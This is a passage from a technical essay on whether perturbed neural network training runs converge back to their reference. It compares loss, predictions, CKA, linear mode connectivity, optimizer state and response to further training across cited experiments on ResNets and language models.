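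A direct test could use Lubana and colleagues' planted cues. An experimenter would copy a network partway through training, perturb one copy, and train both on images in which the box's position always matches the object's class. Testing both networks on images with randomly placed boxes would show how strongly each relies on the box, and networks trained from fresh seeds would provide the baseline. Varying the weight decay would also show whether weight decay restores the balance between cues in a real network, as it does in the two-cue example.

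Modular addition would allow a more detailed test, because an experimenter could compare the frequencies the network uses before and after the perturbation. The timing of the perturbation would matter. When Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer on this task, it reached perfect accuracy on new examples well before its frequencies settled near the end of training. A perturbation between those two points could change which frequencies the network ends up using without lowering its final accuracy.

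## Response to further training

Loss, predictions, representations and weights describe a network as it is now. An experimenter can also disturb two networks in the same way, continue training both, and compare how they respond. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, proposes this as a test of whether two networks are in the same training state. The answer applies only to the kind of disturbance used and the number of further training steps.

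Robust convergence depends on how a system responds to later perturbations, so this test gives more direct evidence of it than comparing the runs at a single point does. A perturbed run could match its reference in loss and predictions but be moved much further by the next perturbation.

Two networks that compute the same function can change by different amounts when trained on the same example. The rescaled ReLU neuron from the first section has weights 3 and 2 in one network and 6 and 1 in the other, so both networks output 6 when the input is 1. Suppose the target for that input changes to 7. With a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient step changes the weights to 3.02 and 2.03 in the first network and to 6.01 and 1.06 in the second. The first network's output rises to 6.13 and the second's rises to 6.37, an increase nearly three times as large.

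### The optimizer's memory

Under AdamW, the next step depends on m and v, the running averages of gradients and squared gradients, as well as on the weights. For a gradient g, learning rate η and weight decay λ, AdamW updates each weight θ as follows:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · m/(√v + ε)

β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AdamW also rescales m and v early in training, when the averages contain few gradients.

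Suppose two copies have the same weight, a v of 1 and a gradient of 1, but m is 1 in the first copy and −1 in the second. With β₁ = 0.9, the next step leaves m at 1 in the first copy and changes it to −0.8 in the second. Ignoring weight decay, the weight falls by η in the first copy and rises by 0.8η in the second.

Liu and colleagues perturbed the weights (θ), m and v separately in their small language model, each at a nominal size of 10⁻⁵. After 200 steps, they measured the distance between the perturbed and reference copies' updates, relative to the size of the reference's update. The mean distance was 0.505 after a change to the weights, 0.507 after a change to m and 0.529 after a change to v, so perturbing m or v separated the updates about as much as perturbing the weights. They found a similar result in OLMo-1B trained mostly with Muon, an optimizer that keeps a momentum average but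 no v, where perturbing the momentum separated the updates by a median of 97% as much as perturbing the weights.

With β₁ = 0.9, only about 0.5% of a change to the average m remains after 50 steps. By then, however, the change has affected the weights, and training can amplify the difference. Copying a network's weights but resetting its optimizer therefore perturbs the run.

### A pulse of weight decay

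Truong's test requires that the same checkpoint respond similarly to further training each time, so Truong first measured how repeatable the response is. Truong trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97, using ten seeds and two weight-decay settings. Truong then took 114 checkpoints from before each network first reached 95% test accuracy and grouped them by weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and training loss.

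The disturbance tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and then restored it. Truong continued training from each checkpoint three times with different batches. Each time, one copy received the disturbance and another trained on the same batches without it. The response is the difference between the logarithms of the two copies' test losses at step 500.

Truong's reproducibility score compares how much the response varies between checkpoints with how much it varies between repeats from one checkpoint:

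ρ = σ²_checkpoint / (σ²_checkpoint + σ²_continuation)

On a log10 scale, the variance of the pulse's effect on test loss was 0.1334 between checkpoints and 0.00945 between repeats, so differences between checkpoints made up a fraction 0.934 of the total. One standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 between checkpoints, but only about 1.25 between repeats. The response is therefore reproducible enough to tell checkpoints apart.

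The score fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000. The differences between checkpoints kept growing, but the random differences between repeats grew much faster. After this much further training, a single continuation is therefore weak evidence about the state it started from.

### Matching checkpoints across runs

Measuring responses requires extra training, so recognizing equivalent states from the checkpoints alone would be convenient. Truong computed fifteen descriptors of each checkpoint, covering the weights, the internal representations and the gradients. Weight norm, training loss and test loss together predicted about 90% of the variation in a typical descriptor. The remaining variation still held some information about the response. Within a run, a checkpoint's deviation from the run's average descriptors predicted its deviation from the run's average response, with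 a correlation of 0.33–0.46 on seeds not used for fitting. This is weaker evidence than the reproducibility result, because some of the same runs had influenced the choice of descriptors.

Truong then used the descriptors to find each checkpoint a partner that would respond the same way, from a run with a different seed and the other weight-decay setting. Adding the descriptors to weight norm and the two losses as matching criteria reduced the average gap between partners' responses by 16.1%.

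That improvement could be an artefact. The descriptors correlate with weight norm and loss, so they give the matching procedure several slightly different versions of information it already has, which may help it fit better. To test this, Truong built placebo descriptors by splitting each real descriptor into a part that weight norm and the losses predict and a remainder. Truong kept the predicted part and swapped the remainders between runs with different seeds, keeping each run's fifteen remainders together. Each placebo descriptor therefore has the same relation to weight norm and loss as the real one.

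Of 100 placebo runs, 30 reduced the gap by at least 16.1%, and the median reduction was 12.9%. The real descriptors' advantage is therefore not evidence that they can identify equivalent states across runs.

A descriptor can predict responses to further training within each run and still fail to match checkpoints correctly across runs. Suppose the response equals the descriptor minus 5 in one run and the descriptor minus 9 in another. A checkpoint with a descriptor of 10 then has a response of 5 in the first run and 1 in the second, so matching the two checkpoints would be a mistake.

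Truong also added an artificial signal to the descriptors to find out how strong a signal had to be for the test to detect it. The test detected the signal reliably once it was about 7.7 times the strength of the corresponding signal in the real descriptors. This result only rules out a strong signal, though Truong takes it as evidence that the test was not simply insensitive. The test would probably have missed a signal as weak as the one in the real descriptors, so the descriptors may still carry a little information that transfers between runs.

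A perturbed run may be easier to match with its reference because the two share their early history. Truong did not test such pairs. Once the perturbed run seems to have recovered, an experimenter could give both networks the same pulse, repeat this with several batch orders, and check whether the two networks' responses differ more from each other than each network's responses vary across repeats.

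### Language models that are harder to fine-tune

Fine-tuning is a larger disturbance, and there is much more evidence about it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different stages of pretraining. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following. They did not find this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

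Springer and colleagues also added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of smaller models. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. They did not train the models further after adding the noise, so the experiment shows how easily a perturbation harms a network but not whether the network would recover.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain such damage through the curvature of the loss. Near the end of pretraining, the gradient is small, so a change Δ to the weights raises the loss by roughly

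½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ. If two networks have the same loss but curvatures of 2 and 10, a change of length 0.1 raises their losses by 0.01 and 0.05.

A falling learning rate may cause the increase in curvature. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. The models' sensitivity to noise was flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose sharply. One of them, SmolLM3-3B, also began to lose more of its general abilities in fine-tuning at that point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, not the number of tokens alone, drives the effect, but acknowledge they haven't proved causation. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the learning rate always fell to zero, and longer training still increased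 sensitivity. The longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of token count and learning rate are hard to separate.

Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, which is the most relevant comparison for judging a return. Some had been trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point of higher loss and so favours flatter regions. After fine-tuning to the same loss on new data, the SAM models had forgotten less of their pretraining. In a larger test, a late phase of SAM training on OLMo-2-1B reduced forgetting after math fine-tuning by 31%.

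A model with a lower loss before fine-tuning can perform worse after it. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained without lowering the learning rate. Its validation loss was 0.127 higher than that of the best conventional schedule, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher than the best conventional model. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal with weight decay. Versions of OLMo-2-1B with losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064 did better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks than one with a loss of 2.6088.

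Longer pretraining doesn't always make a model harder to adapt. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models tended to do better on later tasks if they kept training after their loss had levelled off. Springer and colleagues see no contradiction, because the loss rarely levels off in pretraining on web text.

These studies changed the length or settings of training instead of randomly perturbing a run partway through. They show that models with equal loss can respond differently to further training, but not how often a random perturbation causes such a difference.

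### Warm starts

A network's history can also affect how well it learns from additional data of the same kind. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on half of a dataset until they converged, then on all of it. They compared these warm-started networks with networks that trained on all the data from new random weights. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy on held-out images was:

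| Model and optimizer | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression, plain gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Training the ResNet on half the data first, even for a few epochs, lowered its final accuracy. The warm-started and randomly started ResNets fitted the training images about equally well, so their training loss would not have revealed this difference. The starting point hardly mattered for logistic regression, which has a convex loss.

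Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but those networks took about as long to train as fresh ones. Their final weights correlated little with the warm start, which suggests that they had lost most of what the early training had produced. Ash and Adams found that shrinking all the weights towards zero and adding a little noise before training on the larger dataset was a faster remedy. This deliberate perturbation improved the network's response to further training, so returning to the unperturbed course would have been worse.

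Later work has made the gap look less permanent. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that restarting the learning rate closes it. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), Lyle, Sokar and colleagues improved warm-started networks by temporarily raising the learning rate relative to the size of the weights, which helps a network replace features it learned early. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), penalties on large weights closed the gap in most small models but not in VGG-16, a larger image classifier.

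The disadvantage therefore depends on the later training as well as on the weights. An experimenter who compares a perturbed run with its reference at a low learning rate may find a difference that would disappear after a restart.

### Other disturbances and longer horizons

Two runs that respond similarly to one kind of further training may respond differently to another. In Watts and colleagues' experiments, SAM reduced forgetting most after fine-tuning on computer code or music data and least after fine-tuning on Tülu-3, an instruction dataset that probably resembles the pretraining text more closely. Testing only on Tülu-3 could have made quite different models look nearly equivalent. A clear difference in response is evidence that two runs are not in the same state, but a similar response is evidence of a shared state only with respect to the kind of training tested.

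The result also depends on how long the runs train before they are compared. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) applied weight decay to a 1.4-billion-parameter language model for the first 44% of training and then removed it. The reference run had the same starting weights and data order but no weight decay. When the weight decay ended, the treated run's loss was 0.26 higher than the reference run's, but by the end of training it was 0.0275 lower.

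At the end, the norm of the treated run's weights was still only 60–66% of the reference's. Muon makes updates of roughly fixed size, so each update changes small weights by a larger fraction. To test whether this matters, Arefin and colleagues trained 162-million-parameter models with fixed weight norms and imposed the relative step sizes they had measured in earlier runs. This produced a similar improvement, most of which came from the steps after the decay had ended. The result may not extend to every optimizer, since early weight decay did not help a 405-million-parameter model trained with AdamW.

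In the 1.4-billion-parameter experiment, the two loss curves crossed 73% of the way through training. An experimenter who compared the losses only at that step would have concluded that the treated run had returned, but it was overtaking the reference.

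## The same runs judged by several measures

Most of the studies so far applied one or two measures each, to different networks, so their results are hard to compare. Kwok and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, applying four measures to the same pairs of runs: the distance between the weights, the loss barrier, the loss barrier after matching neurons, and the CKA angle. They also recorded loss and accuracy.

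### Changing a single weight

In the main experiments, the researchers trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. The learning rate rose during the first 2% of training (the warm-up) and then fell steadily. Both copies received the same batches with the same random image distortions, and the software ran in a deterministic mode. They also trained pairs without any perturbation and confirmed that the two copies ended up identical.

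They give the size of a perturbation relative to the network's starting weights. A size of 0.01 means the perturbation vector is about 1% as long as the vector of starting weights. They rescaled batch and Gaussian perturbations to the same length, so only the direction differed.

The final networks performed about equally well. Test accuracy was 88–90% in every setting, and in the standard setting the perturbed networks' average training loss was 0.13, with a spread of 0.01 across perturbation times and sizes. The similarity is partly by design, because Kwok and colleagues chose the length of training so that the average loss would fall below 0.15.

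The loss barriers varied much more. At the start of training, a batch perturbation of size 0.0001 produced a large barrier. The researchers made the perturbation even smaller by applying it to only a fraction of the weights, and found that changing a single weight also produced a barrier. The network has about a million weights, so the magnitude of a typical weight is about a thousandth of the length of the whole weight vector. The change was therefore about one ten-millionth of the length of the starting weights, well below the noise that hardware rounding can cause.

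The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125. Halfway through training, only very large perturbations, about 10% as long as the starting weights, left any barrier.

The network itself must have become less sensitive by step 125. The learning rate was still rising in warm-up, and the copies still had 99.5% of training ahead of them, so neither a falling learning rate nor a shorter remaining run can explain the early improvement. By the halfway point, the lower learning rate and the smaller number of remaining steps may both have contributed.

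At the start of training, batch and Gaussian perturbations both produced high barriers. Later, the direction of the perturbation mattered more, and networks tolerated random noise better than an extra gradient of the same length. A longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network reduced the barriers, but even together they did not eliminate the barriers caused by perturbations at the start.

The effect of weight decay on stability is less clear. The paper's main text reports that it made training less stable, but an appendix reports that it made training slightly more stable, especially just after the start. The two passages also conflict on larger batches. The uncertainty about weight decay is unfortunate because it is one of the few forces that could bring a perturbed network back along a family of equally good solutions.

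### Neuron matching and CKA

A barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function, for example if they differ only in the order of their neurons. Kwok and colleagues checked for this by reordering the perturbed network's neurons to match the reference, and the barriers did not shrink. They argue that a better matching algorithm would probably not change this, since the one they used does reduce barriers between networks with different starting weights, whose neurons share no initial order.

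This argument is fairly convincing for ResNet-20, but it doesn't extend to the fine-tuned transformers in the study, for which the algorithm never reordered any neurons. Transformers also have symmetries inside each attention head that reordering neurons doesn't account for (see the section on linear connectivity).

The CKA results also point to real differences between the networks. The researchers compared the outputs of the last block of layers on 1,000 images, using a version of CKA that corrects most of the bias from small samples. Earlier and larger perturbations gave larger angles between the networks' outputs, and pairs with higher barriers tended to have larger angles. But pairs with no barrier still had an angle above zero, so two linearly connected networks can represent the same images somewhat differently.

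Kwok and colleagues did not report how often the two networks disagreed, but they did average the logits of each perturbed network and its reference. For ResNet-20, this raised test accuracy more when the CKA angle was larger. Averaging identical outputs can't improve accuracy, so the gain is indirect evidence that the networks' predictions differed. The pattern did not hold for a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

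### Distance between weights

For ResNet-20, the barrier rose in step with the logarithm of the distance between the final weights. This relationship was weak or absent for the vision transformer and nearly absent for BERT on several language tasks. It was clearer for OLMo-1B fine-tuned on math problems, so the difference isn't simply between image models and language models.

The distance also depends little on the size of the perturbation. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and perturbed it near the start of fine-tuning. A perturbation of size 0.00001 left the final weights 39.4 apart, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. The barrier was 0.00 in both cases. If the gap between two runs grew by a fixed factor at each step, the larger perturbation would have left the weights a thousand times further apart. Most of the final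 distance must therefore come from training itself.

Pretrained networks were usually harder to push across a barrier than randomly initialized ones, but longer pretraining didn't always help. On two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers after fine-tuning, and OLMo-1B showed a similar trend. This fits the evidence in the previous section that long pretraining can make language models more fragile.

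### Other comparisons of branched runs

In addition to the barrier, Frankle and colleagues report four measures for their branching experiments in an appendix: the distance between the copies' weights, the angle between those weights, the number of images that the copies classify differently, and the distance between the copies' lists of per-image losses.

For unpruned networks, the number of images that two copies classified differently had no visible relation to linear connectivity. It was nearly the same whether the copies split at the start or thousands of steps later, and fell slightly only at the latest split points in two versions of ResNet-20 with gentler learning rates. So copies connected by a low-loss line disagreed about as often as copies separated by a barrier where error reached the level of random guessing.

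The weights of connected copies were also far apart. When two copies of ResNet-20 split at step 2,000, the point from which they are linearly connected, the distance between their final weights was more than half the distance the network travels during training. For ResNet-50, the fraction was about a quarter. The distance fell smoothly as the split came later, with no sudden drop when the barrier disappeared.

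Pruned networks behaved differently. For ResNet-20 with 83% of its weights removed, the copies' predictions became much more alike as the barrier disappeared:

| Pruned ResNet-20 | Reset to step 0 | Reset to step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly connected | No | Yes |
| Test error | about 11% | 8.5% |
| Images classified differently (of 10,000) | about 1,100 | about 350 |
| Largest number possible at that error | 2,200 | 1,700 |
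| Share of the maximum | 50% | 21% |

The last row corrects for accuracy. The first column also matches the rule that two ordinary runs disagree about as often as one of them is wrong, which predicts 11% disagreement here. By the same rule, two ordinary runs with 8.5% error would disagree on about 850 images. The connected copies disagreed on fewer than half that many, so they had more in common than two ordinary runs would.

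It isn't clear why connectivity is associated with agreement in pruned networks but not in unpruned ones. One possible reason is that the connected pruned copies were closer together, separated by about 25% of the distance travelled in training, compared with more than half for the unpruned copies. A network with fewer weights may have less room to vary within a low-loss region.

Frankle and colleagues also measured barriers at every epoch, not only at the end of training. Copies of ResNet-20 that split at step 2,000 were generally connected at every later epoch. But when copies of a pruned VGG-16 split at step 1,000, a barrier appeared quickly, then shrank and was gone by the end of training.

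### Verdicts by time of perturbation

The table combines these results with those of Liu and colleagues, who found very different disagreement rates at nearly equal loss. The first three rows come from Kwok and colleagues and the next four from Frankle and colleagues. Percentages in brackets give the point in training.

| Perturbation | Loss or accuracy | Predictions | CKA | Linear connectivity |
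|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, tiny change at step 0 | Match | Not measured | Clearly different | Barrier |
| ResNet-20, same change at step 125 (0.5%) | Match | Not measured | More similar | Much smaller barrier |
| ResNet-20, change well below 10% at halfway point | Match | Not measured | Similar, not identical | Connected |
| ResNet-20, new data order from step 0 | Match | Different | Not measured | Barrier |
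| ResNet-20, new data order from step 2,000 (3%) | Match | About as different | Not measured | Connected |
| Pruned ResNet-20, new data order from step 0 | Worse than full network | 11% differ | Not measured | Barrier |
| Pruned ResNet-20, new data order from step 1,000 (1.6%) | Near full network | 3.5% differ | Not measured | Connected |
| Small language model, tiny change at step 2,000 (40%) | Within 0.06 | About 27% differ | Not measured | Not measured |
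| Small language model, tiny change at step 4,000 (80%) | Within 0.06 | 1–1.5% differ | Not measured | Not measured |

The table has no columns for mechanism or further training because none of the three studies tested them on these runs. No row has both predictions and CKA. Anyone with the trained networks could fill that gap with little compute by running the test images through them.

The rows for different networks are not directly comparable. The language model changed 27% of its top predictions after a perturbation 40% of the way through training, while ResNet-20 copies were already connected after 3% of training. This doesn't prove the language model settles later, because unpruned ResNet-20 copies also kept disagreeing after they were connected.

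### The basin implied by each measure

Each measure implies a different basin of attraction. If the measure is matching loss, the basin includes nearly every state that these experiments reached by perturbing an unpruned network. The basin must have an edge, since some hardware faults ruin a run, but these experiments did not locate it.

Judged by linear connectivity, the basin starts tiny and grows during training. At step 0, the network doesn't tolerate even a change of one ten-millionth of the length of its weights. Halfway through training, it tolerates changes of around 1%, about 100,000 times larger. The basin is also wider in some directions than in others, since random noise does less harm than an extra gradient.

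When runs are compared by their predictions, whether one returned depends on how much disagreement is allowed. If the limit is 5% of predictions, the language model perturbed at step 4,000 returned and the one perturbed at step 2,000 did not. With a limit of 1%, neither returned, and with 30%, both did. A re-run baseline is less arbitrary, but by that standard unpruned ResNet-20 would hardly ever count as returning, because copies that split late disagree about as much as copies that split at the start.

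The CKA angle also shrinks gradually as the perturbation gets later or smaller, so the experimenter has to choose the limit that defines the edge of the basin. The angle between networks trained from different seeds would provide a reference for that choice.

### Which measures imply which

Passing one test seldom guarantees passing another, so the basins they define are not neatly nested. Weight distance and linear connectivity, for example, can disagree in both directions. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on different halves of a dataset. Some pairs of simple fully connected networks had weight vectors at nearly right angles but almost no barrier between them. Deeper convolutional networks could have a barrier even when the angle between them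 was no larger than for shallower networks without one.

Hepburn and colleagues also looked at shared errors. In a group of linearly connected 22-layer networks, two networks were both wrong on 24.2% of test images and gave the same wrong answer on 19.7%, which is 81% of the images they both got wrong. For networks with different seeds, the share was 56%. The connected group consisted of weighted averages of trained networks, which are probably more alike than separately trained copies. This could explain why the connected networks had a higher share, even though connectivity was found to make no difference to disagreement in unpruned networks.

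A single low-loss region can contain quite different functions, though ordinary training may not find the most different ones. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes connected convolutional networks in one such region that each learned partly by imitating networks from other regions. Combining their predictions worked nearly as well as combining those of networks from separate regions, so they must have made different errors. Without this imitation, the networks became less diverse as they became better connected.

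The table gives a counterexample for each implication that fails. Several come from earlier sections.

| Two networks can share | and still differ in | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Predictions | The language model perturbed at step 2,000 |
| Every output | CKA | A hidden layer stretched in one direction, with later weights that undo the stretch |
| CKA of 1 at a hidden layer | Predictions | Identical hidden layers, with the output weights for two classes exchanged |
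| Every output | Linear connectivity | Two ReLU neurons that swapped places |
| Linear connectivity | Predictions | Unpruned ResNet-20 copies split at step 2,000 |
| Linear connectivity | Weight direction | Fully connected networks at nearly right angles |
| Loss, predictions, CKA and linear connectivity | Mechanism | Two cues that always agree in the training data |
| Every output | Response to further training | A rescaled ReLU neuron |

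The second and third rows show that runs can have similar representations by CKA without making similar predictions, and vice versa. *Not all solutions are created equal* makes the same point for linear networks, illustrating it with a random walk through the weights that keeps changing the hidden representation while the output stays fixed.

Agreement on one measure sometimes guarantees agreement on another. Two runs with identical weights, optimizer states and future batches will match on every measure from then on. Two networks that give identical probabilities on every test input must have the same loss and predictions on those inputs.

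With the formula that Frankle and colleagues use, a zero barrier also implies equal loss. Their barrier B is the highest loss on the line minus the average of the two ends. The highest loss can't be lower than the loss at the worse end, and the worse end is above the average by half the difference between the ends. Therefore

|L(θ_ref) − L(θ_pert)| ≤ 2B

and if B is zero, the two losses are equal. Kwok and colleagues use the same kind of formula as Tran and colleagues, which ignores a steady slope, so a zero barrier doesn't imply equal loss.

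### How tolerances break the chain

Experimenters never find exact equality, so they allow a tolerance. An implication that holds for exact equality may then weaken or fail. The inequality above still holds, but it lets the two networks' errors differ by up to twice the tolerance. Frankle and colleagues measured barriers in classification error and accepted those below 2 percentage points. Two networks with errors of 8.1% and 11.9% could pass if the error rises steadily from one to the other, although few people would say their accuracies match.

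The result also depends on which data and score are used. In one experiment, Hepburn and colleagues found no barrier in test loss between pairs of fully connected networks, but the networks between them were about 16 percentage points less accurate. They attribute this to overfitting, which gave the end points such high test loss that averaging could lower the loss while making the answers worse. In a related pair, a clear barrier on the training data appeared only as a flat stretch on the test data.

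An implication that holds when two runs match exactly can fail completely when they match only within a tolerance. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that represent each input x by a vector f(x) and each class or token y by a vector g(y), and compute the logit for y as the dot product f(x) · g(y). Most classifiers and language models have this form. If two such networks give identical probabilities for every input, and the vectors of at least one of them span all available dimensions, then the vectors f(x) in one network are an invertible linear transformation of those in the other. Their CKA can still be below 1, because the transformation may stretch some directions more than others.

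Nielsen and colleagues proved that this fails if the probabilities are close but not equal, however small the KL divergence. A two-dimensional example shows why. The class vectors for A, B, C and D have length 10 and point right, up, left and down. Each input's f(x) has length 1 and points the same way as its class vector. In a second network, the vectors for B and C swap directions, and so do the f(x) of their inputs.

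Both networks give the correct class a probability of about 99.99%, so they always predict the same class, and the KL divergence between them is only 0.00045. But the vectors f(x) for inputs from A and C point in opposite directions in the first network and are at right angles in the second, and no linear transformation can turn the first arrangement into the second. The CKA between the two sets of f(x) is 0.5. Lengthening the class vectors brings the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero without changing f(x).

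The two networks differ in which wrong classes they give the highest probabilities, and KL divergence gives almost no weight to such tiny probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They also propose another distance, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, and prove that networks close by this distance have similar representations. An experimenter who wants to infer similar representations from similar outputs therefore needs a distance with such a guarantee, because a stricter limit on KL divergence won't help.

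Tolerances also add up across several runs. If each network in a sequence of ten disagrees with the next on 1% of inputs, the first and last could disagree on up to 9%. Linear connectivity has no such limit, because two networks connected to the same reference can have a high barrier between them.

### Flint's definition applied to these runs

Flint's definition requires a system to move from a broad basin into a small target set, and to keep doing so when disturbed. Training fits this definition well when loss is the measure. All weights with low loss form a single target set, and nearly every perturbed run still reached it. This set is broad in the same way as Flint's set of fully grown trees.

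Under linear connectivity, each of the many low-loss regions where a run might end is a separate, small target set. At the start of training, the network is so close to the boundaries between these regions' basins that changing one weight can change where it ends. Within the first few percent of training, ResNet-20 moves far enough into one basin that ordinary noise no longer pushes it out.

There is a good case for calling this robust convergence. Copies of ResNet-20 that split after step 2,000 end in the same region even if every later batch comes in a different order, which is a much larger disturbance than one nudge to the weights. The target isn't trivial, since copies that split at step 0 miss it. An experimenter can also set the target in advance by training one copy to the end and predicting, before training the others, that they will be linearly connected to the first.

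However, the claim holds only for disturbances after the early phase. Over the whole run, training behaves more like Flint's billiard table. These experiments give no evidence that the network was heading for a particular region at step 0.

The shared region may also matter less than it seems, because copies inside it disagree about as often as copies outside it. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions would count any system with an attractor as optimizing, though people usually reserve the word for something more impressive. A region that determines neither the predictions nor the weights may be an attractor only in this less impressive sense.

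A further objection, which is only partly right, is that the copies never leave the region. Flint excludes a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, because the water just stays where it was, and a molecule placed outside wouldn't go back in. Similarly, copies of ResNet-20 that split after step 2,000 are connected throughout, so their connectivity doesn't need restoring. But the target set also requires low loss, and training lowers the copies' loss after they split.

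It seems reasonable to say that ResNet-20 converges robustly to a linearly connected region from about step 2,000, but not from the start. This does not seem to be a return. The pruned VGG-16 copies are a better example of one, because a barrier formed between them and later disappeared.
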